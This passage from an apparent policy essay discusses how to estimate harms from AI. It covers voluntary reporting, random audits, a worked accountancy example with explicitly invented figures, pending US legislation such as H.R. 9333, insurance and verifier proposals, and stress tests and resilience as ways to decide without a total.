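Drug regulators also rely on voluntary reports, and researchers have measured how incomplete these are. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported.

Regulators can still use the reports to spot suspicious patterns. Suppose 6% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 2% of the reports about all other drugs. The ratio of three is a reason to investigate, even if nobody knows how many people took the drug. Analysts could compare AI models in the same way to find possible problems, but they couldn't calculate how often harm occurs. A widely publicised lawsuit against one developer could also raise the ratio by itself.

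Voluntary reports work worst for harms that are common anyway. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after launching it, when a randomised trial found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people who took it as among those who took a placebo. A doctor whose 65-year-old patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect a painkiller. AI harms such as bad investments, failed exams and broken relationships also usually have another plausible cause, so only a comparison group can show how many more of them occur when people use AI.

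AI developers could easily create some comparison groups by releasing a new model to a random half of their users and surveying both halves a few months later. This would show whether the new model does more harm than the old one, but not how either compares with having no AI. That comparison requires people without access to AI, who are becoming fewer and less typical as it spreads. Unlike a drug in a trial, the model may also change partway through the study.

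Random audits could show how much harm goes unreported. The American tax authority audits a random sample of returns as well as suspicious ones, because auditing only suspicious returns would exaggerate how much people cheat. In a hypothetical audit of 20,000 randomly chosen pieces of AI-assisted advice, auditors find 50 that harmed someone. The firms had reported only four of these, or 8%. If firms across the country reported 1,000 cases that year, the true number would be about 12,500.

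With only 50 cases, the share that firms report could be from about 2.2% to 19%, which puts the true number of cases between about 5,200 and 45,000. That range is still much more useful than 1,000 reports with no estimate of how many are missing. But an audit of this size would have only a 2% chance of finding even one case of a harm that happens once in a million uses.

### From exposure to an annual loss

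The following example estimates one narrow harm, the money that clients of accountancy firms in one country lose in a year because AI made their tax advice worse. All the figures are invented. The last column shows how well an analyst could know each input if the records and audits described above existed.

| Input | Best estimate | Range | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces of advice drafted with AI | 2 million | Very narrow | Measured, from the firms' records |
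| Share with a serious error | 3% | 2.7% to 3.3% | Measured, by auditing 10,000 at random |
| Share of similar advice without AI that has a serious error | 2% | 1.7% to 2.3% | Measured, by auditing another 10,000 |
| Errors added by AI | 1 percentage point | 0.6 to 1.4 | Estimated from the two audits |
| Share of errors that the client acts on | 20% | 10% to 40% | Estimated by experts |
| Average loss when the client does | $5,000 | $2,000 to $10,000 | Estimated from past insurance claims |
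| Annual chance of one fault that affects many firms | None | None | Unknown |

The best estimate of the ordinary loss is:

2,000,000 × 1% × 20% × $5,000 = $20 million

Using the lowest value of every input gives $2.4 million, and using the highest gives $112 million. However, the inputs are unlikely to all be at the same extreme. If they vary independently and each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, a simulation gives roughly $5 million to $50 million.

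The calculation also shows that the audits contribute the least uncertainty, so paying to examine another 10,000 files would barely narrow the estimate. The firms would learn more by spending the money on contacting a few hundred clients who received wrong advice and finding out what it cost them.

The 1 percentage point figure is still only valid if the cases accountants handle with AI are as hard as the ones they handle without it, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the error if they aren't. Accountants may use AI mostly for simple cases. The advice written without it would then contain more errors because the cases were harder, and AI would look safer than it is. Randomly assigning similar cases to accountants with and without AI would solve this, if firms agreed to it.

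None of this covers a fault that many firms share. Suppose a model misreads a new tax rule, and firms pass on the same wrong answer in 100,000 cases before anyone notices. If clients act on 20% of the errors and lose $5,000 each time, the total is $100 million. Nobody knows the annual chance of this, but an analyst can calculate how high it would have to be to add more to the expected loss than the $20 million from ordinary errors. The fault would have to happen more than once every five years. If it reached a million cases and cost $1 billion, the threshold would fall to once every 50 years.

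An honest report would therefore estimate ordinary losses at $5 million to $50 million a year and separately list a possible shared failure costing $100 million to $1 billion. It would not give a probability for the shared failure, because nobody knows it, so the two figures could not be added.

Regulators could make the shared scenario more realistic by finding out how many firms depend on the same model. EU financial firms already have to keep registers of their technology suppliers. A similar register for AI would have to include indirect suppliers, because ten accountancy programs with different names may all use the same model.

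Publishing the ordinary range every year would let other people check it. Suppose a statistical agency published 20 ranges for different harms, each with a 95% chance of being right, and later audits found that only 15 contained the true figure. If the errors were independent, chance alone would produce a record this bad about once in 400 times, so the agency should widen its ranges. Nobody could score the estimate of the shared failure this way, which is another reason to keep it separate.

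### Proposals in Washington

A bill in the US House of Representatives would deal with part of the definitions problem. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) would have NIST bring together companies, academics and others to define nine terms, including "vulnerabilities" and "catastrophes". NIST would also set up a national database for voluntary reports of AI flaws, and would report to Congress within three years.

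Under the bill, a flaw counts even if it has harmed no one. NIST would only consider a voluntary process for actual incidents and assess whether tracking them would be useful and worth the cost. Even if the bill became law and worked perfectly, the database would list flaws but include no exposure data and not require losses to be recorded.

The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9333 by 29 votes to none in June 2026. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills approved in committee over the summer had reached the House floor. H.R. 9333 doesn't appear to have moved since, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

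The budget is also likely to be small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 9720, AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024), a cost estimate for a similar earlier bill, assumed three employees and $3 million over five years. That would pay for meetings and guidance but few audits. If an expert costs $100 an hour and takes 15 minutes to review one piece of advice, auditing 20,000 pieces would cost $500,000 for one profession for one year.

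NIST's AI centre would be a natural place to do this work, but Congress gave it at most $10 million for the 2026 financial year. A bill would give the centre $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the congressman behind the bill called that amount "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment.

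The incident database is the first of Allen's four recommendations in the CSIS paper, and he argues that the other three depend on its data. He also wants state insurance regulators to identify which AI losses insurers exclude, and to make insurers state for each type of policy whether it covers AI. This information would help analysts interpret the small number of AI claims so far, because a low count is weak evidence of low losses if most policies exclude AI.

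Another recommendation is for governments to license independent organisations to verify how safely companies use AI. Connecticut plans to license up to five in a trial from July 2027. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, objects that companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose the agencies that rated their securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Allen replies that verifiers would need a public licence, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, funded Allen's paper.

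A licence doesn't remove the incentive to please a client. A stronger remedy is to change who chooses and pays the auditor. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned pollution auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central fund, and the auditors reported pollution more truthfully. Governments could assign AI verifiers in the same way.

Finally, Allen recommends that the federal government prepare to cover catastrophic AI losses that strike many companies at once. He models this on nuclear power insurance. He cites a report by insurers and researchers suggesting that private insurance might pay roughly the first $500 million, and a pool funded by the AI industry the next tens of billions. The government would pay only for losses beyond that, so companies would still have a reason to prevent disasters.

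Allen argues that Congress can't set this up responsibly without loss data. But records of ordinary failures would be of little use in estimating the chance of a $50 billion loss, so waiting for the data might not help much. Defining which events qualify may be more urgent. After the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack, Merck and its insurers argued until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

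Jackson and colleagues argue that progress depends on having an organisation to keep risk models up to date, which none of these proposals would create. SaferAI's cyberattack estimates, for instance, described the AI of October 2025, and many stronger models have appeared since. A permanent organisation could revise its estimates after each major release and keep a public record of which predictions failed.

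Jackson and colleagues also recommend tiered disclosure, in which different readers see different amounts of detail. For a model of a biological attack, the public might see the final range and main assumptions, while approved researchers would also see the probability of each step. Only a few officials would see which step an attacker would find easiest. This protects dangerous information and trade secrets, but prevents most critics from checking the figures that matter most.

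The body would need funding from a source with no stake in the answer. Developers would prefer low estimates, and a government might prefer whichever estimate suited its policy. A levy on large developers, fixed regardless of the findings, would reduce the problem.

### Deciding without a total

Even this design seems unable to produce a credible estimate of total harm, because the risk of rare, extreme harms would remain unknowable. Audits describe last year's models, and an entirely new kind of disaster may have nothing in common with the failures in any database. The other estimates would still be useful, because frequent losses are worth reducing for their own sake and many decisions don't depend on the total.

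Sometimes a decision-maker needs to know only whether a probability is above a certain level. The precaution described earlier cost $10 billion and halved the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe. It is worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe is above:

$10 billion / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.2%

This reasoning becomes dangerous when someone sets the damage so high that any precaution looks worthwhile, even one that does great harm itself. Delaying a useful medical AI system can cause deaths, so the calculation has to include the harm that precautions do.

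Governments can also use capability thresholds, which work even if nobody agrees on the chance of an epidemic. But somebody still has to choose the thresholds, and a poorly chosen one could be costly or useless.

Stress tests don't need probabilities. The US Federal Reserve checks whether large banks have enough capital to survive an imaginary recession, with unemployment at 10% for example. A regulator could ask hospitals, banks and power companies what they would do if the most widely used AI model gave subtly wrong answers for a week, or stopped working for a month. It might learn that a hospital couldn't prescribe drugs without the model. Stress tests cover only disasters that someone has imagined, but they often expose weaknesses that would matter in others.

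Better incident reporting may reduce harm even if it never produces a good estimate. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures. Depending on the type of risk, between 70% and 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would effectively reduce it. The survey assumed that each measure would be required by law and overseen by competent regulators, so the results probably overstate what a voluntary scheme could do.

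In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Many such measures don't depend on knowing how much harm AI causes. A hospital with offline backups can recover from a ransomware attack whether or not the criminals used AI, and a bank that phones customers before large transfers can stop a fraudster whether they clone a voice or imitate it themselves.

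Even rough estimates of frequent losses would help governments decide how much to spend on resilience and which weaknesses to fix first. Resilience measures such as backups and phone calls help a society recover from damage, but they would be no use in a catastrophe that left no survivors.
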